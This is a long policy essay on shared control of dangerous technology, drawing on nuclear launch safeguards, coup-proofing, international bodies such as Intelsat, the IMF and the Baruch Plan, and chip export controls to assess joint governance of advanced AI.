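The Air Force denies Blair's claim. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

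Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches were normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist included turning the switch that unlocked the missiles but had no step for entering a code. By March 1978 a new checklist included that step, and crews would receive the code only with a launch order. Blair also quoted the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to that history, in 1977 the command needed to remove the code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability".

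Blair's documents strongly suggest that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, so the lock gave almost no protection against the crews themselves. The two sides could still argue about whether a row of zeros that nobody has to enter counts as a code, but that question is less important.

The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. It decided to let one officer sleep during a shift and needed a technical safeguard to compensate. According to Blair, crews had been breaking the two-person rule all along by sleeping on duty, which left one officer alone with the controls.

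### One person gives the order

None of these safeguards limits the American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, if warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military leaders, who explain the options. The president can choose a prepared plan from a book in a briefcase that an aide carries, and then reads out codes from a personal card. The codes only prove that the president is speaking, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

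In a 2021 memorandum, General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, placed himself in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not in the chain of command. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that one person appears to hold the authority to order nuclear use in practically every nuclear-armed state, not only the United States.

Many people still have to carry out the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the command network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. But the Air Force designed the launch procedure so that a few refusals wouldn't stop a launch. Wiese reports that several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles if every underground crew is compromised. The Air Force also screens its officers,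 partly to remove those who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

Suppose five two-officer crews can vote to launch a missile, and each officer independently has a 10% chance of refusing a valid order. Both officers in a crew must agree, so each crew has an 81% chance of voting to launch. Two votes are enough, so the crews block the launch only if at least four of them don't vote, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. If each officer has a 30% chance of refusing, the chance of the crews blocking the launch rises to 20%, and the aircraft could still launch the missile. This 2-of-5 rule makes sense for a military that worries more about a failed launch than about a bad order.

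Officers have a weaker check on the president because they must obey only lawful orders, and an attack can break the laws of war if, for example, it is disproportionate. The Congressional Research Service expects questions about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. That could prevent a disaster, but only if the president is willing to listen. No president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so there is no record of how well this check works.

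Speed is the main argument for sole authority. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, which might be too little time for a committee to assemble.

This argument doesn't apply when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first and no attack is on its way. Some members of Congress therefore want to limit first use. One bill would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war hasn't been declared. Notification would give opponents some warning, but not a veto. A government writing rules for AI-controlled weapons could separate the two situations more clearly by letting one commander order the defence against an incoming attack but requiring several approvals to start an attack.

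### Thor: a launch that needed two governments

A president can dismiss an officer but not another country's government. In February 1958 the United States agreed to put Thor missiles in Britain, and eventually deployed 60, each with a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) traces the negotiations and what happened afterwards.

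Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles, and American officers were in charge of the warheads. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead, so the British alone could have fired only an unarmed missile. The British crews got their launch orders from the Air Ministry, and the Americans got theirs from Strategic Air Command. This was a 2-of-2 rule in which the key holders answered to different governments, so each government had a physical veto.

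The British veto was stronger than the American one. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British. But the Thors never had permissive action links, and the British crews might have found a way to arm the warheads without the Americans. One launch officer remembered devising ways round the dual keys as "a game we all played", though apparently with good intentions. In 1960 another officer accidentally armed a warhead by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then corrected the fault on all the missiles.

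The pressure to be ready for war also weakened the arrangement. The original plan was to store the warheads separately from the missiles, which would have been a much stronger safeguard than a key. But getting the missiles ready would then have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at one central base, or 24 hours if they were at the four main missile bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were attached. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the decision was taken to attach them. An American official had trouble seeing how the United States could still claim exclusive custody when it really controlled only one of two keys.

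A joint AI project would face the same temptation. In a crisis, somebody would point out that reassembling the key to the weights takes hours and ask to keep the model running, which would let the host copy it.

Joint decisions also require that the parties can reach each other. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's bombers and Thor missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, recalled that he repeatedly tried to contact the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command but got no answer from either until the crisis was over. His senior staff officer remembered continuous communication with both. If Cross was right, he was in charge of the British keys to the missiles during the crisis without political guidance.

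### Weapons in Ukraine, launch authority in Moscow

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and about 2,600 smaller weapons. But Ukraine couldn't fire the missiles. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the former Soviet republics' joint forces held launch authority, and the command cables ran directly to Moscow.

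Ukraine couldn't stop a launch through the command system either, though it would have been a target in any nuclear war that Moscow started from Ukrainian soil. At a meeting of Ukraine's Defence Council in April 1992, the head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems confirmed that, without Russia's consent, Ukraine could not add the "blocking button" its government wanted. A week later the Ukrainian parliament called for "technical means" of preventing launches from the country's territory.

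Custody still gave Ukraine a good deal of bargaining power. President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfer of the smaller weapons to Russia in February 1992 because he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them. He resumed it in April after Yeltsin agreed to a verification procedure. Ukraine could also have refused entry to the American inspectors for an arms reduction treaty, so the United States had to negotiate with Ukraine as well as Russia. In January 1994 Ukraine secured fuel for its nuclear power stations as compensation for the uranium in the warheads.

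Given more time, Ukraine might have turned custody of the weapons into control. The Belfer Center says that Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to develop what it lacked in a relatively short time. Volodymyr Horbulin, who became national security adviser in 1994, later recalled that the country had neither the money nor the time to turn weapons that depended on Russian maintenance into an independent deterrent. Both may be right, since Ukraine could have had the engineers for the project but not the money. The Kyiv Independent's summary, that Ukraine could only store the weapons, fits 1991 better than 1996, by which time a determined government might have achieved more.

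The soldiers' loyalties mattered as much as the codes. In February 1992, six bombers flew from a Ukrainian base to Russia and never came back. Ukraine began swearing in the forces on its territory, and by mid-1993 the troops guarding its main warhead stores had taken the Ukrainian oath. The top missile commanders remained under their oath to the defunct Soviet Union until early 1994, so for months the guards and the commanders had sworn loyalty to different states.

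The last warheads left Ukraine in May 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain had assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

### Data centres under other states' rules

Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal for chips that accept only jointly signed rules, a country could host a large data centre without being able to change what its chips may do. If it weren't one of the approvers, its position would be much like Ukraine's. It couldn't lawfully train a forbidden model, but it could refuse inspectors, prevent anyone from removing the chips and demand something in return for cooperating. The approvers should expect it to do all three if relations turn bad.

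Locks gave Russia and the United States more than four years to negotiate while the warheads remained in Ukraine. A lock on AI chips might hold as long but be less useful, because AI can change so much in four years. The approvers would need a plan to recover or disable the chips within months.

A host would also have some advantages that Ukraine lacked. It could stop work at the data centre without anyone's permission by cutting off the electricity. And if it had copied a running model, all it would need to use the copy is enough chips outside the agreement, whereas a state with a locked warhead has to defeat the lock or rebuild the weapon.

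Dependence on maintenance carries over better to AI. Ukraine's missiles needed Russian servicing, and some of Russia's own missiles needed servicing from a Ukrainian factory. At the April 1992 meeting, the factory's chief designer suggested exchanging one service for the other. Chips whose permissions expire every few months would deliberately create the same kind of dependence, and states that each supplied something the others needed would find it harder to leave the arrangement.

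The story's ending is a warning to smaller partners in a joint project. If the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan gave up their half of the data centres in exchange for written assurances, they would lose their best way to make the United States keep its word.

### Dividing an army to prevent coups

Rulers who fear their own generals often divide armed force among rival services, a strategy called counterbalancing. These services are typically presidential guards, militarised police and militias outside the army's chain of command. Forethought's suggestion that armies buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers rests on a similar idea.

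The best evidence comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines data on countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies. The dataset for the book that followed covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). The dataset records who supervises, staffs and equips each force and where it is deployed, so researchers can tell real counterweights from forces that exist mostly on paper. Unlike many earlier studies, it includes rulers who fell as well as those who survived.

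Counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, but it doesn't deter them. Countries with counterweights don't have fewer attempts, and the odds of an attempt go up in the year after a ruler creates a new force.

Ghana is the cautionary example. President Kwame Nkrumah expanded his presidential guard and planned a national militia. Army officers saw this as the start of a plan to abolish the army, and they resented losing money and recruits to the other forces, according to *Erica De Bruin's How to Prevent Coups* (The Page 99 Test, 2020). They overthrew him in February 1966.

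Whether a new force makes a ruler safer overall depends on how much it raises the chance of a coup attempt and how much it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. About half of all coup attempts succeed. In a made-up example, suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and so a 2% chance of losing power. If a new force raises the chance of an attempt to 6% for one year, the ruler is safer that year only if the force also cuts the success rate from a half to below a third. Once the chance of an attempt falls back to 4%, any reduction in the success rate makes the ruler safer.

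The kind of force seems to matter too. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Counterweights also make a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another in 1965 turned into a civil war.

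De Bruin acknowledges that new forces may not cause the rise in coup attempts, since the data can't rule out that rulers create them when they already sense a coup coming. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* studied the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013 and found that an incumbent's risk of falling to a coup stayed constant even in autocracies that had taken precautions. A reviewer for the research institute PRIO was also unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a measure that makes coups more likely to fail but provokes more attempts could leave the total risk about the same.

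For AI, the more serious limitation is that De Bruin's book covers coups against rulers and leaves out self-coups by leaders already in office, which are what a president with a loyal robot army would carry out. Dividing an army among five services does little to restrain a president who commands all five, and counterbalancing may even help such a leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds from coups between 1950 and 2017 that plotters are less likely to capture a leader who has a presidential guard, and that coups are more likely to succeed when they do capture the leader. A guard that protects a president from coups also makes a president who breaks the law harder to remove.

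### What goes when AI carries out the orders

De Bruin's case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, suggest that rival forces help defeat coups because some soldiers have reasons to fight back. Members of a presidential guard may expect a new regime to demote them or disband their unit, so they resist to protect their own positions. This explanation fitted the cases much better than the theory that plotters can't coordinate because officers in separate services seldom meet.

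Robot forces have no careers to lose, so they wouldn't have that motive unless somebody gave it to them. Buying them from several suppliers would copy the structure of counterbalancing without the motive that seems to make it work. An army could train each force to defend the constitution against the others, but then a faulty instruction or a hacked sensor might start a civil war, a risk that counterbalancing already raises with human forces.

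Switching to robots could also be dangerous. If officers see an AI-run force as the first step towards replacing them, they have the same grievance as Nkrumah's officers, and their time to act on it is running out. A government would probably be safer adding such a force gradually and telling existing units what their future role will be.

In nuclear command, automation would remove less of the restraint that comes from officers being able to refuse, because the launch system can already work even if many of them do. Automation would also have benefits, since software doesn't fall asleep on duty or take bribes. But the president would no longer need to worry that an order might shock too many officers into refusing, and there might be nobody left to ask whether it was legal. Software could flag an order that might be illegal, unless the president was able to have that function removed.

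Thor's two vetoes also depended on people. The American officer at each site answered to Washington and the British crew to London, and neither government could retrain the other's staff. If one AI system operated both keys, whoever controlled its software would hold both vetoes. Two governments sharing an AI-run weapon would each need either their own system, on hardware the other couldn't alter, or a human officer with a separate key.

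A human key holder helps only if the machine can't proceed without them. A Minuteman crew can refuse to turn its keys, but other crews can still launch the missile. An officer who supervises 10,000 drones is in much the same position if the commander can override their objection.

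## Do international bodies bind their strongest member?

Britain could block the launch of a Thor missile because a British officer held one of the two keys. States that share a satellite network, a lending fund or a uranium plant usually vote instead, and the strongest member can ignore a vote if the others have no way to make it comply. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the strongest member wanted something the others didn't.

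### How the United States kept control of Intelsat

The United States didn't need partners when it started Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his AI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the country had a large technological lead and committed itself to an international system before consulting anyone else. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that reached developing countries, whereas the telephone company AT&T was planning one that would mostly serve rich countries.

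The interim agreement of August 1964 based votes on expected use. The treaty's annex lists the American share as 61.0%, as printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought gives 60.1%, but the 19 founding shares add up to 100% only with the annex's figure.

| Founding members | Share of votes |
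|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Fifteen European states together | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |

Most matters needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. The other 18 members had 39 points between them, so the United States could veto any of these fourteen.

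The United States in turn needed 12.5 points from the others. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so at least one European state had to agree. But for several decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with those three countries even if all of Europe objected. It had insisted on including the three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

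Europe's veto over the other listed matters weakened as Intelsat grew. Newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Once newcomers had about 4.4%, they and the three non-European allies would together have 12.5%, and with their support the United States could pass every listed decision without a European vote. At the 17% limit, the United States would still have a majority, with 50.6% of the votes (61 × 0.83). A starting share of 60.1% would have left it with 49.9%.

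Even the quorum favoured the United States. A meeting needed members with at least 69.5 points, so the United States could prevent one by staying away. The Europeans couldn't, because the four non-European countries, including the United States, had exactly 69.5 points between them.

COMSAT, an American company, cast the United States' votes and also managed the system. It chose the contractors, although the committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. The allies could therefore object to a large purchase, but COMSAT decided which purchases to propose.

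### Fewer votes, but plenty of leverage

The United States had promised in 1964 to negotiate a permanent agreement later. Forethought describes this promise as a concession made in exchange for early control, since everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent terms, which took effect in February 1973.

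No member could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. If the United States alone objected, the others could pass the decision by the second route. To block it, the United States needed three more governors on its side.

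| Stage | US share | Could the US pass decisions alone? | Could it block them alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61.0% | Yes, except on 14 matters | Yes |
| Interim rules, newcomers at their limit | 50.6% | Yes, except on 14 matters | Yes |
| From 1973 | At most 40% | No | No |
| Privatisation, July 2001 | 21.8% (ownership) | No | No |

This was a real concession, and COMSAT also lost its role as manager by 1979. But Intelsat had already made the decisions the United States cared about most. It had chosen the high-orbit satellites the US government preferred, and it had achieved global coverage in 1969.

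During the negotiations for the permanent agreement, the United States wanted to keep a ban on regional systems that would compete with Intelsat, but the other members loosened it. By 1984 the United States wanted Intelsat to have competitors. In *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, Reagan (1984) declared that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest" and promised only to consult Intelsat about them. Under the permanent agreement, Intelsat's members could respond with recommendations but couldn't forbid a rival system.

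The duty to consult had some effect. The US Congress made approval of rival systems conditional on completing the consultation and avoiding significant economic harm to Intelsat. But these were domestic limits on American policy, which Congress could change.

*Telecommunications* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes what followed. The company PanAmSat began launching competing satellites in 1988, and rivals complained about Intelsat's tax advantages and legal immunity. Intelsat's decision-makers also found government control too slow, and in 1999 they announced that Intelsat would become a private company. A US law of 2000 then made Intelsat's licences to serve American customers depend on how it privatised. Comsat owned only 21.8% of Intelsat when the change took effect, so the United States influenced Intelsat far more through its market than through its votes.

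Forethought uses Intelsat's history to make a good case that a joint AI project is feasible. The partners signed the interim agreement two years after the US law that set up COMSAT, and Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months later. That history is much weaker evidence that a joint project can restrain the United States. In the early years the members took most decisions unanimously, and the United States got the system it wanted. It accepted limits as its technological lead was shrinking, whereas a lead in AI might grow. The agreement also didn't stop the United States when it later wanted competitors to Intelsat.

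### A veto with one sixth of the votes

In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, the United States can veto major changes with only about 16.5% of the votes. Votes depend mainly on each member's quota, which roughly reflects the size of its economy. Changing the quotas or the founding articles takes 85% of all votes, so any member with more than 15% can block a change. No other single country has that large a share, but Japan, China and Germany have about 17.5% between them and could block a change if they acted together.

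The IMF's threshold for amending its articles has moved to suit its largest member, the United States. The original articles required 80% of the vote, so the United States couldn't block an amendment with its current share. A revision that took effect in 1978, when the American share was around a fifth, raised the requirement to 85%. Lowering it again would also take 85%, so the United States can block that change.

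The United States can veto some IMF decisions, but it cannot pass any on its own. Most need a simple majority, for which it would have to find another third of the votes. This gives its partners much more protection than they had under Intelsat's interim rules. Its veto can still delay changes that other members have agreed to. In 2010 IMF governors approved reforms that doubled quotas and moved more than 6% of quota shares to emerging economies, but the reforms took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved them.

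The IMF was less successful at making the United States follow a rule it no longer wanted. Under the original system, other governments could exchange dollars for American gold at a fixed price. President Nixon ended this in August 1971 without consulting the IMF. The other members had no practical way to make him resume the payments, and the 1978 revision legalised the floating exchange rates that followed.

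### What the Security Council's vetoes block

A substantive resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. Each of these five can therefore block a resolution against itself, whatever the other members want, even when it is breaking the rules. In October 1986 eleven members supported a resolution calling on the United States to comply with a court ruling on Nicaragua. Three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The vote split the same way in February 2022, when Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine.

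The UN Security Council's five permanent members have cast roughly 300 vetoes since 1946, most of them by the Soviet Union or Russia and the United States. This number understates the deadlock, because governments often drop resolutions they expect to be vetoed. Yet under the same rules, the Council went from adopting about 15 resolutions a year through 1989 to about 60 a year over the next 35 years. Some of the increase came from renewing more peacekeeping missions, but much of it probably came from the end of the Cold War, which gave the permanent members fewer reasons to block one another. Britain and France cast no vetoes for more than 35 years after 1989.

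So deadlock depends at least as much on who the veto holders are as on how many there are. The earlier 41% chance of deadlock among five key holders was based on the assumption that each refused independently. In the Council, the chance is close to zero on some subjects and close to 100% on others.

It also matters whether a body counts silence as refusal. In the UN Security Council, a permanent member that abstains or stays away doesn't block a resolution. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council, so it couldn't veto the resolution recommending military help for South Korea. If resolutions had needed signatures from all five permanent members, the boycott would have blocked this one.

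A veto also can't stop other states from acting outside the Council. In 2003 the United States and Britain sought a resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, which France threatened to veto. They failed to win support for the resolution and invaded anyway.

### The Baruch Plan: punishment without a veto

In June 1946 the United States proposed an agreement on atomic energy under which no country could use its veto to protect itself from punishment for violations. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech in which Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, license and inspect the rest, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

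Baruch's reason was speed. The authority would have plants in many countries, and he warned that a government that seized one might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A debate over punishment could last until the bomb was ready. The host of a shared AI data centre could cause the same problem by seizing it, probably in much less time.

Without its veto, the Soviet Union would have been outvoted. The Security Council then had eleven members, seven votes were enough to pass a decision, and usually only Poland could be relied on to side with Moscow. That December, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Although the rule looked impartial, it would have let America's friends decide on punishments.

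The two sides also disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working. Until then, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors while the United States kept the world's only atomic weapons. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order. Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko had proposed banning the production and use of the weapons and destroying existing stocks. The United States would then have lost its advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

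The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had left the veto alone. The American report on which he based it had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, so his position on the veto did make the plan harder to accept. But the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collects Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several sufficient causes. They also conclude that by the middle of 1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had.

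The bargaining continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 essay that draws lessons about superintelligence from the episode. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 with much weaker powers.

The plan never took effect, so nobody knows whether the United States would have handed over its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe still find it significant that influential people in a country with a monopoly on such a weapon seriously considered giving it up. Their history also suggests that such support can disappear within months, and that some of it was cynical from the start.

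### Eurodif: Iran owned a share but got no uranium

Eurodif was a consortium that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations at a plant in southern France. Iran bought a stake in the mid-1970s, when the Shah was planning a large nuclear programme. It held the stake through Sofidif, a joint company owned 40% by Iran and 60% by France. Sofidif owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10%, which entitled it to buy a tenth of the plant's output. Iran also lent $1 billion towards construction.

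The stake gave Iran very little control. Iran could be outvoted inside Sofidif before Sofidif voted in Eurodif, and the plant ran on French technology under French law. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government stopped its payments and abandoned much of the Shah's programme. When it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. The two countries settled the money dispute in 1991, with France paying about $1.6 billion in total. Iran kept its shares but received no enriched uranium from the plant.

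France had a reasonable argument that Iran had broken the deal first, and many governments were glad that France kept the uranium from revolutionary Iran, so the case doesn't show that hosts will cheat loyal partners. But Iran couldn't get its share by invoking a contract, because all the machinery was in France. A country whose stake in an AI project was access to a data centre abroad would be in the same position if its relations with the host broke down.

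Excluding a partner also had a drawback. Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home, and Iran eventually built its own plants. If the host of an AI project cut off a partner, the partner might start a rival project, though the host might already be too far ahead to catch.

### Did CERN last because it controls so little?

CERN, the European physics laboratory, has lasted more than 70 years with one council vote for each member state, even though Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Disagreements have mostly been about money. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Britain refused in 1968 to help pay for a larger accelerator, then took part after CERN found a cheaper design.

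CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A government that took control of CERN would gain expensive equipment and findings that everyone else could also read. CERN gave away its most influential invention, the World Wide Web, in 1993.

The same governments behaved differently when a technology promised military power. Britain had tested an atomic bomb before CERN opened in 1954, and France soon began working towards one. Neither put its weapons programme into a joint laboratory. This supports the view that CERN lasted partly because its product conferred little power, but doesn't prove it. Most European countries also can't afford to build accelerators alone, which gives members a reason to stay whatever CERN produces.

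CERN provides even less evidence on whether an international body can bind a superpower, because the United States is an observer, not a member. The United States can work with the laboratory without giving European governments the power to outvote it.

### Which bodies strong states agree to join

| Body | Who could act alone? | Who could block? | What did the strongest member give up? | What happened when interests diverged? |
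|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 rules | The US, on most matters | The US; the Europeans together on some matters | Full control of major decisions | The members mostly reached unanimous decisions |
| Intelsat, 1973 rules | Nobody | The US with three other governors | Its majority, its sole veto and management | The US authorised rivals |
| IMF | Nobody | The US, on decisions needing 85% | Control of ordinary decisions | The US ended gold payments and delayed reforms |
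| Security Council | Nobody | Any of the five permanent members | Very little, because it has a veto | Members vetoed resolutions or acted outside the Council |
| Baruch Plan | Nobody, on punishment | No single state, on punishment | Nothing, because the plan failed | The Soviet Union built a bomb |
| Eurodif | France, in practice | France, in practice | Some output and profits | France withheld Iran's uranium |
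| CERN | Nobody | A large enough group of members | Extra votes for paying more | Members left, rejoined or changed the project |

The table can't show how often international rules bind strong states, because those states choose which rules to accept. In the bodies that worked, the strongest member either began with a veto or a dominant position, or risked little by sharing control. The Baruch Plan, which would have governed atomic energy, a decisive technology, and removed the veto, never came into force.

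Studying only the bodies a country chose to join can mislead. Suppose governments propose 100 bodies, 50 that would let the United States keep control and 50 that would bind it. It joins 45 of the first group and five of the second. Anyone who studies the 50 bodies it joined will find it following the rules in most of them, but in 45 of them the rules don't require it to do anything it dislikes.

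Bodies that a strong state refused to join are therefore especially informative. One is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beneath the high seas. The United States rejected the founding treaty's original terms in 1982, partly because it could be outvoted. Revised terms in 1994 guaranteed it a seat on the authority's council, but the Senate never approved the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without waiting for the authority.

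The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the best counterexample, because for some years it constrained the United States on important matters. In 2003 it ruled against American steel tariffs, and President Bush removed them within weeks. The European Union had been ready to impose tariffs on American exports, and the threat of such retaliation made the WTO's rulings effective. But new appeal judges needed every member's consent, and from 2017 the United States blocked all appointments. By December 2019 the appeal body had too few judges to hear new cases, so the United States had shut it down without leaving the WTO.

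### Which case is most like advanced AI

The closest comparison is atomic energy in 1946. One country had a temporary lead in a technology that might let it dominate the others, and its rivals had to decide whether to trust a shared authority or develop the technology themselves. Any country that hosted a shared plant could also use it to make weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several weaknesses in this comparison. Governments owned the nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. AI is harder to monitor and already has great commercial value, which makes a strict monopoly more costly. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. In 1946 everybody had also seen what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Most of these differences make control of AI look harder, although today's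 powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did then.

Intelsat is a better guide to how a US-led AI project might start, since AI is also commercial and the United States again has the lead. But a satellite network couldn't help its owner disarm the other members, so Intelsat is a poor guide to how an AI project might end. Iran's place in Eurodif resembles that of a junior partner in an AI project, but Iran could eventually learn to enrich uranium itself, while an AI system might improve faster than an excluded partner could catch up. The IMF and the Security Council show how vetoes work among governments, but neither produces a technology that could let one member do without the others. CERN would be a good model only for AI research whose results the members were happy to publish.

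The United States now needs some of its allies to make advanced chips, which gives them one advantage they lacked in 1964. Forethought points out that the United States had no comparable need for foreign satellite technology. This dependence might end, though, if the United States built its own chip industry or owned enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat's members could wait nine years for fairer voting rules because their bargaining position was improving, but partners in an AI project would be wiser to demand those rules at the start.

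## Can chip controls reach everyone they need to bind?

The United States depends on allies to make advanced chips, but it decides almost alone who may buy them. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. A body that jointly governed chips would need at least as much reach, so it would probably face gaps similar to those in the American controls.

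### One government decides

Other governments have no vote on these licences, and the policy changes with American politics. The US still considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, but bars sales of the newer Blackwell generation (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the annual defence bill.

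The president is best placed to capture this arrangement, and Nvidia has good access to him. The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted giving $25 million towards Donald Trump's White House ballroom. After Huang was removed in November, Trump had also helped him get his job back. Nobody has shown that any of this affected a licence, but if it had, the Japanese and Dutch governments that rely on the controls couldn't do much about it.

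The AI Overwatch Act, a pending bill, would add a second American check on advanced chip sales by giving Congress 30 days to block a licence. If Congress did nothing, the sale could presumably go ahead, a weakness that OpenAI's safety committee shares.

### What four suppliers could withhold

Four other places supply things that American chip designers would struggle to replace.

| Supplier | Main contribution | How soon a cutoff would reduce chip production |
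|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | Slowly, because factories would keep their existing machines |
| Japan | Specialised materials and other chipmaking equipment | Probably within months for materials |
| South Korea | Much of the fast memory that AI chips need | Probably within months |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most advanced chips | Almost at once |

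Each of the four therefore has something close to a veto over new chips, but not over chips that American companies already own. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so it could keep training models through a long dispute.

None of the four seems to have used this leverage to limit what American companies do with AI. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted their own exports of chipmaking equipment after the United States pressed them to. The Dutch government asserted some independence in September 2024 by taking over the licensing of two models of ASML machine that had needed American permission, but to do so it had to adopt a restriction the United States wanted.

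Another bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their rules. Faisal notes that negotiators softened one part, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban. The change matters to ASML, which expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, but it still leaves the decision to the US government.

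The suppliers are understandably cautious, because they depend on American customers and, to varying degrees, on American military protection. They might do better if they acted together and asked for something modest, such as a vote on any rules built into the chips they help make.

### The hardware a treaty needs is the least ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working.

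| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Needs engineering | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registries |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

Most of the mechanisms that would be most useful for verifying a treaty are in the bottom two rows. Requiring several parties' signatures for a training run would be the most direct form of shared control, but nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one signatory doesn't answer.

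Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. The H100 can also prove to an outsider what software it is running. As of the April paper, this worked for one chip at a time, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands.

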